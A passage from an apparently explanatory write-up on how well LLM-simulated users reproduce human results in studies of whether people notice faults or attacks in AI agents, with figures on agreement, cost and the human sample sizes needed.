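Here p is the probability that an effect exists, calculated separately from the human and simulated data. If the human data make an effect 99% likely and the simulated data make it 20% likely, agreement is about 0.21. The version that Liu and colleagues used also penalises effects in the wrong direction. The best combination of model and role scored 0.53 across the 12 experiments, although the human evidence for the chosen effects was so strong that a faithful simulation could have scored close to 1.

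A second score compares the sizes of the human and simulated effects. The best result was 0.265. Because the original measurements contain some noise, even a perfect imitation of people would score only about 0.93. Some models got the overall scale of the effects about right, but none reliably reproduced which effects were larger than others. The correlation between human and simulated effect sizes never exceeded 0.31.

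This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to choose between security warnings by testing them on simulated users. If 40% of simulated users notice a fault when shown one warning and 20% when shown another, that is only weak evidence that the first warning would work better on people. More detailed roles may not help much. Adding a demographic profile improved agreement on conclusions for nine of the ten models, but adding a life story brought no consistent further gain. Larger models weren't reliably better either.

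### What to give simulators and what to give people

Simulated users are well suited to finding broken tasks, because they can do this without being careless in the way people are. HAT-Lab rehearsed each scenario ten times. Researchers could instead run 200 conversations per scenario, with simulated users who phrase their requests in many different ways. Some of the requests should be as short as the ones people write. If the fault appeared in all 200 conversations, it would probably fail to appear for fewer than 1.5% of such requests. Jain and Sandhu estimated that one of their better user models cost $0.0175 per conversation, based on public prices. At that rate, the 1,800 conversations needed for all nine scenarios would cost about $32, plus the cost of running the agent.

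Simulated users could also be the first to try the pilot in which someone who knows about the fault looks for evidence of it. If they repeatedly fail to find any, the evidence may be missing. If they find it, the evidence exists, but people still may not look for it.

Simulated users can help researchers screen out faulty variants, such as a warning that appears too late, a fare page that shows the wrong price, or a version of the task that ends before the fault occurs. Researchers shouldn't use them to decide which of two working warnings is more effective.

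Claims about how often users notice a fault or raise a false alarm require data from human participants. Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggest using simulators to compare agents broadly, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks. For a rare outcome such as noticing an attack, the study with people can't be very small. Estimating a rate of about 8.6% to within three percentage points takes roughly 340 encounters, each with a different person, regardless of how many simulated conversations were run first.

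Researchers could rely more on simulated users if they predicted human results in scenarios their designers hadn't used to tune them. Matching HAT-Lab's overall reporting rate of 8.6% would be weak evidence, because researchers could keep rewriting the simulated users' instructions until they got that figure.
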